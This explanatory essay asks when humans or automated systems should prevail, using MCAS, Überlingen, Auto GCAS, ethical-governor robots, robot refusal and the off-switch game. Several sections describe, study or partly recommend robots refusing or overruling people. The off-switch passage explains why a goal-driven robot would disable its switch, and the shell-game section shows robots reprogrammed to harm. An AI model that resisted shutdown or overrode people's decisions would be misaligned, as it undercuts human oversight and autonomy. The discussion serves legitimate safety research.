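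Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018 after taking off from Jakarta with a left-hand sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, found that the faulty sensor was the only one feeding MCAS. The pilots had no way of knowing this because the flight manual and training "did not include information about MCAS", according to a passage quoted in The Phnom Penh Post's *Damning report issued Lion Air crash*.

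As the aircraft left the ground, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down and the captain trimmed it back up more than 20 times in about six minutes, while the first officer searched the handbook for a checklist that fitted the problem. The captain then passed control to him without explaining how much trimming the aircraft needed. The first officer trimmed in shorter bursts that weren't enough, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The captain may have been countering MCAS by feel, without understanding the problem well enough to describe it.

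The same aircraft had behaved the same way on its previous flight, but that crew survived. With an off-duty pilot also in the cockpit, they flipped two cut-out switches that disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, then moved the stabiliser with a hand wheel for the rest of the flight. This is good evidence that the override could work, at least with a third pilot watching. But the crew's entry in the maintenance log was incomplete, and nobody repaired the fault before flight 610.

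### The Ethiopian crew and the cut-out switches

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the US aviation regulator, the FAA, reminded pilots to use the cut-out switches if the stabiliser kept moving by itself. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used them on 10 March 2019, when a faulty sensor again set off MCAS shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2019) describes what the flight recorders captured. The stabiliser's position is in trim units, where a lower number means more nose-down.

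| Seconds after MCAS first acted | What happened | Stabiliser afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | MCAS pushes the nose down for nine seconds, from 4.6 units | 2.1 |
| 12 | The crew trims up briefly | 2.4 |
| 20 | MCAS pushes down again | 0.4 |
| 28 | The crew trims up for longer | 2.3 |
| 35 | The first officer calls for the cut-out switches and the captain agrees | 2.3 |
| 41 | MCAS commands nose-down a third time, but nothing moves | 2.3 |
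| 106 to 114 | The first officer tries to trim by hand and says it isn't working | about 2.1 |
| 191 | The crew trims up electrically, twice, for a moment | 2.3 |
| 200 | MCAS pushes down for about five seconds | 1.0 |

The recording ends about 20 seconds later. All 157 people on board died.

The switches stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser stuck in a badly nose-down position. The engines were still near take-off power, and the aircraft was soon flying faster than its limit of 340 knots. Air loads rise with the square of speed, so they are about 85 percent higher at 340 knots than at 250. The crew could not turn the hand wheel against them. They apparently restored the power to get the electric trim back, which also reactivated MCAS.

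Earlier 737s had separate cut-out switches for automatic trim and for the pilots' own electric trim. On the MAX, either switch cut off both. Pilots of earlier models also had a more instinctive override, since pulling back the control column stopped the stabiliser from moving nose-down. Boeing removed this override for MCAS because it had designed the system to operate when the pilot was already pulling back.

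To override the system, the crew therefore had to recognise the problem, trim most of the way back, operate the switches and keep the speed down while false stall warnings were going off. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted activation within about four seconds. In 2020, a US House of Representatives committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic.

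Investigators still disagree about how much the crew's actions mattered. According to Flightradar24's *Ethiopian 302 final report*, the Ethiopian investigators named MCAS alone as the probable cause. American investigators argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, and NTSB (2023) criticised the Ethiopian report for paying too little attention to human performance. In AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, John Lauber, a former NTSB member, warns that safety lessons will be lost if investigators leave out other contributing factors.

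Lauber is right that designers need to know why the crew left the engines at high power, which is a reason to study the pilots' actions but not to blame them. Holding the pilots mainly responsible would make them a moral crumple zone for a system that Boeing had connected to one sensor.

Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months. Boeing says that MCAS now turns on only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and is limited so that pilots can override it with the control column. If the two sensors disagree, MCAS stays off because it cannot determine which one is wrong. This is reasonable because the aircraft rarely needs MCAS and can fly without it. If both sensors failed in the same way, MCAS could still act wrongly, but only once, and the pilots could hold the nose up by pulling back on the column.

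### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev 154 with 60 passengers collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had working TCAS units. The German accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructed the events second by second in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

A TCAS unit sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft. It works out each aircraft's distance from how long the reply takes and reads its altitude from the reply itself. Every second it recalculates the time until the two aircraft are closest. At high altitude it announces traffic about 48 seconds before that point and issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend, at about 35 seconds. The Boeing and the Tupolev were closing at about 710 knots and were 7.1 nautical miles apart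 when the advisories came, a distance they would cover in about 36 seconds.

The two units exchange messages so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. Here both aircraft were at about 36,000 feet, with the Boeing about 50 feet lower, so its unit issued the instruction "descend" and the Tupolev's issued "climb".

A single air traffic controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft and, at a second workstation, a delayed airliner on another frequency. His colleague was resting, a practice management had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual conflict alert on his screen. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to phone him 11 times.

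The controller noticed the conflict 43 seconds before impact and told the Tupolev to descend. The order took almost eight seconds to say, and as he finished, the pilot was pushing the nose down and TCAS was announcing "climb, climb". A copilot with no official role on that flight said, "It says climb." The instructor, who was in command, answered, "He is guiding us down." The controller then repeated the order, which seemed to confirm it. The Boeing's crew followed their own TCAS advisory and descended too. They reported this by radio 13 seconds before the collision, but the controller didn't hear them.

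The controller's order to descend would have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, because the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. If the Tupolev had stayed level instead, the Boeing would have passed about 700 feet below it, by a rough calculation that leaves out a later advisory to descend faster. So the Tupolev's crew would have survived if they had ignored both the controller and TCAS. The controller's order was fatal because the Boeing was already descending as its part of a TCAS plan that he couldn't see.

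TCAS could reverse its advisories if a crew flew the wrong way, but EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) explains that the version in use would not do so while the aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in altitude. These two stayed at nearly the same altitude as they descended, so TCAS did not reverse its advisories, and the Boeing's crew died even though they had followed theirs.

### The rules before and after

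The rules were unclear about which instruction the Tupolev's crew should follow. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, said that nothing in its TCAS procedures should prevent captains from exercising their "best judgement and full authority". In its guide, the manufacturer called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, but also told pilots to follow TCAS when the two conflicted. The Tupolev's manual gave air traffic control the main role in preventing collisions, yet prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS advisory.

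The Boeing's crew followed their country's standard procedures, as FlightGlobal reported. Its report that the Tupolev's crew also followed theirs is only partly true, because their manual supported both obeying the controller and obeying TCAS. Once the controller had ordered a descent and TCAS had issued a climb advisory, the crew could not do both. The BFU counted their descent against the advisory as an immediate cause of the accident, and the contradictory rules as a systemic cause.

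There had been a clear warning 17 months before the Überlingen collision. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) describes a near-collision between two wide-bodied aircraft over Japan on 31 January 2001 that injured passengers and crew. As at Überlingen, a controller's instruction conflicted with an advisory, and a crew flew opposite to the advisory. The investigators' report came out on 12 July 2002, 11 days after Überlingen. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic agency, had also been preparing a safety bulletin, *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), whose first example was a controller's instruction opposite to an advisory, but the collision happened before the agency could publish it.

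ICAO asked governments to take urgent action in August 2002 and changed its procedures the following year. Under the new procedures, pilots must follow an advisory "even if there is a conflict" with a controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. But they need not comply if doing so would endanger the aircraft, and warnings about a stall, wind shear or the ground take precedence.

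The BFU justified this rule by arguing that a pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". At night and at that closing speed, the crews could see each other's lights but could not judge height or distance until the last few seconds. Despite his senior rank and thousands of hours of experience, the instructor had no way to find out what the other aircraft was about to do.

Engineers also corrected the reversal fault. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* (2011) required new larger aircraft to carry the improved version, 7.1, from March 2012 and older ones to carry it from December 2015. Since 2025, European rules have also allowed a newer system, ACAS Xa.

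A clearer rule doesn't guarantee that people will follow it. Learmount, in FlightGlobal, describes a later incident in which a Boeing 767 crew ignored a "descend" command and climbed because a controller told them to, while an Airbus crew followed a "climb" command. The aircraft missed each other by 400 feet vertically and half a kilometre horizontally.

In 2004 Vitaly Kaloyev, who had lost his wife and two children in the Überlingen collision, killed the controller, Peter Nielsen. Three years later a Swiss court convicted four other employees of the air traffic company over the collision and gave three of them suspended prison sentences. Nielsen had made mistakes, including telling the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left. But he had not chosen to work without a conflict alert or telephone lines, and he could not see the TCAS advisories.

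### The F-16 that takes over

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have lost consciousness, become disoriented or fixed their attention on a target. DefenceTalk reports 34 such F-16 crashes in the US Air Force between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control in these cases. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory, estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of these crashes.

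The system uses GPS to locate the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard at that moment. It carries out this manoeuvre only when the predicted path is about to come within a safe margin of the ground.

Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres a second. If the system pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity), the aircraft follows a circle with a radius of roughly

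*v*²/4*g* = 250²/(4 × 9.8) ≈ 1,600 metres.

The aircraft loses about 1,600 × (1 − cos 30°), or 210 metres, before it is level. Because the aircraft is falling at 125 metres a second, the system has one second left to act when the height is about 340 metres. A real system needs more room to roll the aircraft upright and to allow for errors in the map. But if it acted at 1,000 metres, more than six seconds before it had to, it would interrupt many pilots who were about to pull up themselves.

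Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, describes requirements that limit when the system may act. In order of priority, they are:

1. Do no harm. The system must not put the pilot or aircraft in danger, for instance by manoeuvring on bad data.
2. Do not impede. It must not interfere with a pilot who is flying low on purpose.
3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

Although the system is built to prevent collisions, it ranks that goal last because pilots would turn it off if they found it intrusive, as some operators found the automatic switcher in the Birmingham experiments. The order also means that the designers accept some crashes that an earlier, more cautious trigger would have prevented.

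Two chevrons on the head-up display show the pilot that a takeover is approaching by moving towards each other as the time runs out. The pilot can cancel the recovery by holding down a switch on the control stick. The pilot therefore keeps final authority, but the system takes over if the pilot does nothing.

Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee from an allied country who blacked out from the force of a turn. The system pulled his F-16 out of its dive. His instructor could radio him but could not fly his aircraft.

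Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the highest total, 12 saves involving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's page lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Either figure is about one save a year, compared with 2.6 crashes a year in the earlier period. Fewer F-16s now fly, and not all of them have had the system throughout, so the difference neither contradicts nor confirms the 98 percent estimate.

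A list of saves also leaves out unnecessary takeovers. Before the system entered service, testers flew 141 hours and triggered about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Those tests are strong evidence that the manoeuvre works, but weaker evidence of how often it would interrupt pilots on ordinary missions.

### What differs between the systems

| | MCAS before the redesign | TCAS at Überlingen | Auto GCAS |
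|---|---|---|---|
| Data | One sensor, with no cross-check | Its own radio link, plus the altitude that the other aircraft reports | GPS and a terrain map |
| Time for the person | Minutes, in repeated rounds | About 35 seconds | A second or two |
| Task | Lower the nose at a high angle of attack | Increase the vertical distance between two aircraft | Do not hit the ground |
| What the person could see | The trim wheels turning, but not why | The advisory, but not the one in the other cockpit | A countdown on the display |
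| If they disagree | MCAS started again after each interruption | The pilot decided, under unclear rules | The system acts unless the pilot cancels |

A machine's data matters most when it doesn't depend on whatever has misled the person. GPS still works when a pilot blacks out, and a transponder still works in the dark. On the 737 MAX, the same faulty sensor gave the pilots a false stall warning and caused MCAS to push the nose down, so the machine's action looked like confirmation of the warning.

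The tasks also differ in how completely the designers could state them. An F-16 pilot almost never has a good reason to hit the ground, so the system needs very little information about the pilot's aims. MCAS's instruction to lower the nose at a high angle of attack was just as precise, but it was only a means of avoiding a stall. When the sensor reading was wrong, MCAS followed the instruction exactly and endangered an aircraft that was not about to stall.

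More time should strengthen the case for letting the person prevail, because the person can use it to investigate and correct a mistake. The Lion Air crew had several minutes, far longer than anyone at Überlingen, but could make little use of them because they didn't know that MCAS existed.

### Testing the two simple rules

If the aircraft itself, and not only its manual, had followed the rule that the human always wins, both 737 MAX crews would probably have survived. One pull on the control column or one press of the trim switch would then have stopped MCAS for good. The redesign of MCAS moves towards this rule.

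The same rule gives no clear answer at Überlingen, because the humans disagreed. The controller wanted the Tupolev to descend, its copilot seemed to want to climb, and the Boeing's captain was descending in response to an automated advisory. If "the human" means the captain, the Tupolev's captain did prevail, and the aircraft collided.

The rule works worst in the F-16. An unconscious pilot can't make decisions but may still have a hand on the stick. If the system treated any pressure on the stick as a decision, a limp arm could fly the aircraft into the ground. George McGee's Tesla had a similar problem when his foot was on the accelerator as he reached for his phone. An override should require an action that people are unlikely to take by accident.

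The opposite rule, that the machine always prevails, would have saved the trainee, and it would have prevented the Überlingen collision if it had applied in both cockpits. On the 737 MAX it would have been disastrous, because only the pilots' resistance kept the aircraft in the air. The rule also doesn't settle conflicts between machines. ICAO ranks a ground warning above a TCAS instruction because an aircraft told to descend may be close to a mountain.

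The case for obeying TCAS at Überlingen rests on more than the machine's accuracy. Much of an advisory's value comes from the other crew following theirs, just as driving on the right is safe only if everyone does it. A captain who makes an exception, however thoughtfully, endangers people in another aircraft who are relying on the rule. This is a good reason to limit a captain's discretion over TCAS, but it doesn't apply to the 737 MAX, where no other crew was relying on MCAS.

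The expected-cost rule explains these differences better than either slogan because it compares the person's chance of error with the machine's in the particular situation. An unconscious pilot is almost certain to fail, and so was MCAS with a broken sensor. Nobody can do that calculation in a cockpit with 35 seconds left, let alone one second. Designers and regulators have to do it beforehand and choose whether the person or the machine acts by default. Mathematical models of deference can make the conditions for that choice more exact.

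Designers can decide who acts by default separately from who has final authority. Auto GCAS acts by default and lets the pilot cancel. On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot similarly flies the TCAS advisory, and a pilot with good reason can disconnect it and take over. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) lists this option as an additional capability. Pilots of the original 737 MAX supposedly had final authority as well, but their trim switches delayed MCAS by only five seconds at a time, and the switches that stopped it for good also disabled their electric trim.

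## Robots built to overrule a person on ethical grounds

Auto GCAS is easy to justify because an F-16 pilot almost certainly wants what it does. Overruling a person is harder to justify when they have chosen an action that the robot's program classifies as wrong. The best-known early design was for armed robots, whose operators might order an attack that the laws of war forbid.

### The ethical governor

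Between 2007 and 2009 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his colleagues designed an "ethical governor", named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. For each proposed attack it checks four things:

1. Has the robot identified the target with enough certainty? Planners set the threshold before the mission.
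2. Does the attack comply with every prohibition, such as the ban on attacking hospitals?
3. Do the mission's rules of engagement positively require the attack? Permission alone is not enough.
4. Can the robot attack while keeping harm to bystanders within a limit? The program tries each weapon and release position, discards any that would break a prohibition, and picks the one that should do least damage.

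If any answer is no, the robot does not fire.

The team tested this in simulation. In one scenario, based on a real event in 2006, a drone finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocks the attack because a cemetery counts as protected cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy is surrounded by a hospital, an apartment block and a taxi. The governor finds a release position that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi.

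The amount of harm the governor tolerates depends on a rating of the target's military necessity, from 1 to 5. In the prototype, a rating of 5 permitted even high collateral damage. The values were hypothetical, but someone would have to choose the ratings in any real version. A commander who gave every target a 5 could weaken the governor without overriding it.

### Stopping a shot and forcing one

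Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, set out what happens when the operator disagrees with the governor:

| Governor's decision | Operator wants to | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | Hold fire | Use one control, with immediate effect and no explanation |
| Hold fire | Fire | Acknowledge each rule the shot would break, and get a second authorised person, ideally a superior, to confirm |

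In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Arkin compared the first kind of override to "a big red button". The second kind also sends an automatic report to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues think it may be wise to leave out the second kind, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

The main reason for the asymmetry is that nobody can undo a mistaken shot, while a commander can often make up for a mistaken refusal. Requiring both the governor and the operator to agree before firing reduces wrongful shots but increases wrongful refusals. Suppose the governor allows one in 20 unlawful attacks and the operator fails to stop one in ten of those. Only one in 200 unlawful attacks then goes ahead. If the governor also blocks one in 20 lawful attacks and the operator stops one in ten of the rest, the two together stop more than 14 percent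 of lawful attacks. This trade-off is worthwhile if an unlawful killing is much worse than a missed target. The calculation holds only if their mistakes are unrelated, and one false intelligence report could mislead both.

The other reason is responsibility. Once people force the robot to fire, Arkin and colleagues treat it as an extension of the soldier and hold those people responsible for what it does.

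Taken literally, the override logic has a dangerous flaw. A single signal reverses the governor's decision, whichever way it went. Suppose an operator uses the signal to stop a permitted attack, and then an ambulance drives up and the governor changes its decision to "hold fire". The operator's signal would now reverse that decision and allow the shot. The designers probably did not intend this, since they give separate procedures for stopping and forcing an attack. A stop control should prevent firing whatever the governor decides.

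A broader objection is that holding fire is safe only when nobody needs defending. If the robot is guarding a village under attack and wrongly refuses to fire, villagers may die, much as a delivery robot's caution endangered a wheelchair user. Arkin and colleagues would allow people to set aside the laws of war only in an "imminent catastrophe", a condition they take from the philosopher Michael Walzer. But acknowledging every broken rule and finding a superior takes time, and people have very little of it in a catastrophe.

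The checks also depend on the robot's description of the scene. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, point out that ethical guidelines are abstract, so a programmer has to reduce each one to a single interpretation and turn continuous sensor readings into yes-or-no facts, such as whether a given distance from a cemetery is too close. If the software labels a farmer as a fighter, the later checks may all pass. Arkin's team assumed that accurate identification would become possible, so the governor doesn't address the hardest part of the problem.

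Another question is who should answer for a mistake that nobody forced the robot to make. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that it would be unjust to hold a commander responsible for what a fully autonomous weapon does. Arkin and colleagues reply with a "responsibility advisor", software that requires the operator to review each of the mission's obligations and type their name to accept responsibility. This records who agreed to answer for the mission, but it does not help that person foresee that the weapon will misidentify a farmer. The operator could therefore become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a mistake they could not foresee. In the published test, an experimenter played a new user and confirmed that the right warnings appeared, so there was no evidence yet that the warnings improved anyone's decisions.

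### The shell game

A governor that can only block actions cannot help someone who is about to make a mistake while the robot is idle. Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield, then both at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, worked on robots that step in. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), they imagine a person playing a shell game against a swindler, with a robot assistant that can see which cup hides the ball.

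In the laboratory, two 60-centimetre Nao humanoid robots played the game. One stood in for the person and walked towards one of two spots on the floor, which represented the cups. The other was the assistant, and the experimenters had told it which spot would win. About once a second, the assistant's program simulated five possible actions: doing nothing, walking to either spot, or pointing to either spot.

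To predict the results, the program took the "person" to be heading for whichever spot lay closest to its direction of travel. It extended both robots' paths and assumed that they would stop if they came within half a metre of each other. It also assumed that the "person" would go wherever the assistant pointed. It then scored each predicted outcome for the "person" with the formula

*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25))),

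where *d* is the final distance in metres from the losing spot. Ending on the losing spot scores 0.08, and ending a metre away scores almost 1. If the best and worst actions differed by more than 0.2, the assistant carried out the best one.

Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the one line of code that determines whose score counts:

| Version | What it maximises | If the "person" heads for the winning spot | If the "person" heads for the losing spot |
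|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The person's score | Does nothing | Points to the winning spot, and the "person" switches |
| Competitive | Its own score | Goes there itself and blocks the way | Goes to the winning spot and lets the "person" lose |
| Aggressive | The person's score with a minus sign | Points to the losing spot, and the "person" switches | Does nothing |

They acknowledge that this is unsurprising because the outcome follows from the formula. The experiment also can't show whether real people would trust the assistant, because its "person" was a robot programmed to follow pointing. But it illustrates that a robot must predict what will make someone lose in order to help them avoid it, and that a program can use the same prediction to cause the loss.

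In an early version of the paper, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) still advocated ethical robots but wanted laws to prevent their misuse. By 2018 they had "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (Robohub, 2018), Winfield explains that he had changed his mind about whether the benefits outweighed the risks. A dishonest manufacturer could build in subtle bad behaviour, a user or technician could choose bad settings, and a hacker could invert the rules of a whole fleet.

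One defence is to make the robot check its ethical rules with a secure server. In the 2016 version, a robot that failed this check would shut down, and in the 2018 version it would carry on without the rules. Neither is clearly safe. A care robot that shuts down while lifting a patient could injure them, and one that carries on would be working without its ethical rules when someone may be attacking it.

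Vanderelst and Winfield's 2018 conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. They argue that explicit ethical rules concentrate a robot's behaviour in a few places, which makes it unusually easy to turn into a weapon. But a driverless car already has to predict where pedestrians will walk to avoid them, and a hacker could misuse that prediction even if the car had no ethical rules. Removing the rules takes away an easy way to make a robot harmful but leaves most of the dangerous ability. The worry is more serious for a robot that also models what people want and whom they trust.

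### What a formal proof covers

Winfield also worked on checking such robots mathematically. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues built an ethical layer that can veto bad plans and generate rescue plans. They gave it Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws, in order of priority: prevent harm to humans, obey orders, and protect yourself. They chose these laws because they are simple and well known, but accept that the laws would not work as a real code.

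In one trial, a Nao robot standing in for a person ordered the ethical robot to go to a dangerous object, then walked towards the object itself. The ethical robot set the order aside and moved into the path of the "person" until the "person" stopped. Once the "person" seemed safe, the ethical robot carried out the order. It walked twice as fast as the "person", an advantage that a real robot might not have.

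The team verified the decision code by model checking, in which a computer searches every combination of inputs the code could receive for one that breaks a stated property. For the first law, the property was that the robot picks an option only if it puts the person in no significant danger, or if the alternative would put them in more danger. The computer checked 1,192 states in under a minute when there were two options, but the team gave up after a week when there were three. They then added assumptions, such as that if A is safer than B and B is safer than C, A is safer than C, which let them check 1.7 million states in about three days for each property. The robot compared five options in the rescue trials, but the team considers the three-option proof sufficient because the planner adds three at a time.

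The proof shows that the program follows its rules for the combinations it covers. It assumes the predictions are correct, so if the simulation wrongly predicts that someone will turn away from a hazard, the verified program will let them walk into it. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that they can show the program acts "for the right reasons", but not that it always does the right thing. The proof also doesn't show that the rules are good. The Waymo cars that drove past school buses might have passed a similar check, because they were following a programmed priority not to block a bus.

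The simulation also assumes that the person does not know which objects are dangerous. Similarly, only the assistant in the shell game knows which spot wins. This assumption makes intervention look better than it often is. A robot designed with it would stop a firefighter from entering a burning house as readily as it would stop a toddler.

### Refusing a command

A robot can also object by declining to act, which leaves the person free to do the task some other way. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five conditions for accepting a command. The robot must know how to do the task, be physically capable of it, be free to do it now, have an obligation to the speaker, and break no norm by complying.

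In their demonstration, a person told a Nao robot at the edge of a table to walk forward. It refused because its sonar detected no support ahead. When the person repeated the command, it replied that walking forward was unsafe. The person then said "I will catch you", which the program treated as an exception to its safety rule, and the robot walked forward at the next command.

This exchange is better than an override button in one way, because the person changed the robot's decision by supplying a missing fact. But the robot could not check the person's promise to catch it. IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* notes that the robot put its own safety above an order, which reverses the priority of Asimov's second and third laws. Trusting the person is reasonable when only the robot might be damaged. If a child were sitting below the table, the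 promise should not be enough.

In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) base a user's right to override a machine's refusal on who is at risk. Users may override the refusal if the command endangers only themselves, but not if it endangers people nearby, because those people can't consent to the risk. This distinction is sensible, but they then let users insist on unethical and illegal commands as long as the users understand the violation and accept liability. One of their examples is an assistant that refuses to send phishing emails. The recipients have not consented to fraud, and the sender's liability would help them only after they had lost their money.

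### Guide dogs and intelligent disobedience

Guide dogs learn to refuse a command to step forward when a car is coming, which trainers call intelligent disobedience. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) describes how a robot could do the same. The robot needs standing goals, such as keeping the handler safe, and must work out what the handler wants now and how the handler plans to get it. It then checks whether that plan conflicts with its standing goals. If so, the robot can suggest an alternative, ask a question or, if necessary, refuse.

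A robot that infers the handler's plan can object earlier. In Mirsky's example, the next turn is safe but the route leads to a crossing that the handler can't manage, so the robot immediately proposes another route. The handler then has time to discuss it, which is much better than a sudden refusal at the kerb.

The guide dog is a persuasive model because its refusal serves the handler's own goal. The handler wants to cross the road safely, and the dog has noticed a danger that the handler hasn't. Mirsky assumes that the robot and the person fully agree on goals in this way, and recommends starting with settings where they do. Navigation is suitable because its goals and rules are fairly clear and sensors give quick feedback. In surgery, education and mental health, Mirsky expects designers to favour compliance.

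One of Mirsky's examples goes too far. In it, a grammar checker corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion. Unlike a person whose dog stops for a car they haven't seen, the user has already seen what the program detected and decided against the change, perhaps because a contract needs that exact wording.

There is little evidence yet that robots can refuse unsafe commands as guide dogs do. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) proves that a follower can prevent harm in a mathematical model, but the hazards in that model never change, unlike those in traffic. *See Spot Guide* (2024) compared a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot with a guide dog and listed intelligent disobedience as only "possible" for the robot.

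### A care robot and a refused tablet

Arkin told Robohub that he believed his framework could also apply to personal care robots. Suppose a 78-year-old woman with heart failure lives alone, and each morning a robot brings her a tablet that stops fluid from building up in her body. One day she refuses it because she has a three-hour journey to her grandson's wedding and the tablet makes her need the toilet constantly. She understands what the tablet is for and what may happen if she misses it.

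The case for intervention is serious. Repeated missed doses could put her in hospital, and people often underestimate a risk that builds up slowly. Her family may have bought the robot because she skips tablets. Instead of accepting her answer, the robot could remind her again, call a nurse, refuse to help her get ready, or crush the tablet into her tea.

But the decision concerns her own body, and she knows things the robot doesn't, including how much the wedding matters to her. Doctors generally have to respect a competent adult's refusal, even of life-saving treatment, and it would be odd to give a machine more authority than a doctor. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can make their own decisions, and an unwise choice alone does not show that they can't.

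A robot can include her right to choose in its calculation and still override her. Charisi and colleagues describe a system by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson that learns ethical preferences from example cases, with whole-number ratings for features such as harm, benefit and respect for autonomy. Suppose a robot simply added up such ratings. Hiding the tablet in her tea might score +2 for benefit and −1 for autonomy, a total of +1. Accepting her refusal might score −1 for harm and +1 for autonomy, a total of 0, so the robot would hide the tablet. A competent refusal should instead work like the prohibitions in Electric Elves, which removed an action from consideration before the program compared the rest.

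The robot should therefore check that she knows which tablet it is, mention the risk once, offer to bring it after the journey if her prescription allows, and accept her answer. It should tell a nurse only with her prior consent, because her medical information is also hers to control.

Several facts would change this:

- She is mistaken. If she thinks she has already taken the tablet, the robot should tell her. This is the situation in the shell game, and if she then takes it, nobody has overruled her.
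- She can't make the decision today. If she is suddenly confused and can't understand or weigh the information, the robot should call someone qualified to assess her. It still should not force the tablet on her, because it could easily mistake deafness or irritation for confusion.
- Someone else is in danger. If the medicine prevents seizures and she is about to drive, the robot may refuse to help her drive and should raise the alarm. The danger to others justifies keeping her off the road, but it doesn't justify drugging her.
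- She made an agreement in advance. If she once asked the robot to call her daughter whenever she skipped a dose, the call carries out her own wishes, though she can cancel the arrangement while she is competent.
- The robot's records are wrong. Her doctor may have stopped the prescription yesterday, in which case her refusal prevents an error.

If she is unconscious, she can't refuse, and the robot should call for emergency help at once, following any instructions she has left.

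Arkin's asymmetry applies here too. One word from her should immediately stop the robot from doing something to her body, but if she demands a double dose of a strong painkiller, the robot may decline to fetch it and call a nurse. Slavkovik and colleagues would let her insist, since she is the only one in danger, but a pharmacist could refuse to hand over the extra tablets without taking control of her body. The mathematical models of obedience treat a person's "no" mainly as evidence about what would be best. Here it is also a decision she is entitled to make, even if the robot is right about the tablet.

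## Mathematical models of when a robot should obey

If a person stops a robot, that is evidence that the robot was about to do something the person would dislike. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this idea to work out when a robot has a reason to let someone stop it. The paper was a response to the worry that very capable machines might disable their own off switches. A robot on its way to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off. If its program only maximises the chance of delivering the coffee, it has a reason to disable the switch, even though nobody programmed it to protect itself.

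### The off-switch game

The game has one robot, one person and one proposed action. The robot can:

- act at once, which leaves the person no chance to stop it;
- switch itself off;
- propose the action and let the person either allow it or switch the robot off.

The action has a value *U* to the person, which may be negative, and switching off has a value of 0. The person knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value of *U*. The robot tries to get the person the highest value it can.

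Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always allows good actions and always stops bad ones, letting the person decide is never worse than the robot's best alternative. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This is because deferring to a perfect judge gives the average of *U* with every negative value replaced by 0, which can't be less than the plain average of *U* or less than 0.

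Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4:

| Choice | If the action is good | If it is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let a perfect judge decide | +10 | 0 | 6 |

A robot that is 99 percent sure should still ask, although deferring is worth only slightly more than acting (9.9 versus 9.8). At 100 percent the two are worth the same, and the robot has no reason to keep its off switch working.

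The person's choice has to depend on *U*. If a faulty power supply cuts out half the time regardless of what the robot is doing, the average in the example is 1, which is worse than acting. The robot would therefore guard against power cuts but not disable its off switch.

The theorem also assumes that the robot is already working for the person's benefit. It assumes that asking has no downside and gets an immediate answer, so the robot doesn't have to plan for delays as Electric Elves did. Finally, it assumes that the game is played only once and that the person's answer is the robot's only way to learn more about *U*.

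### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*.

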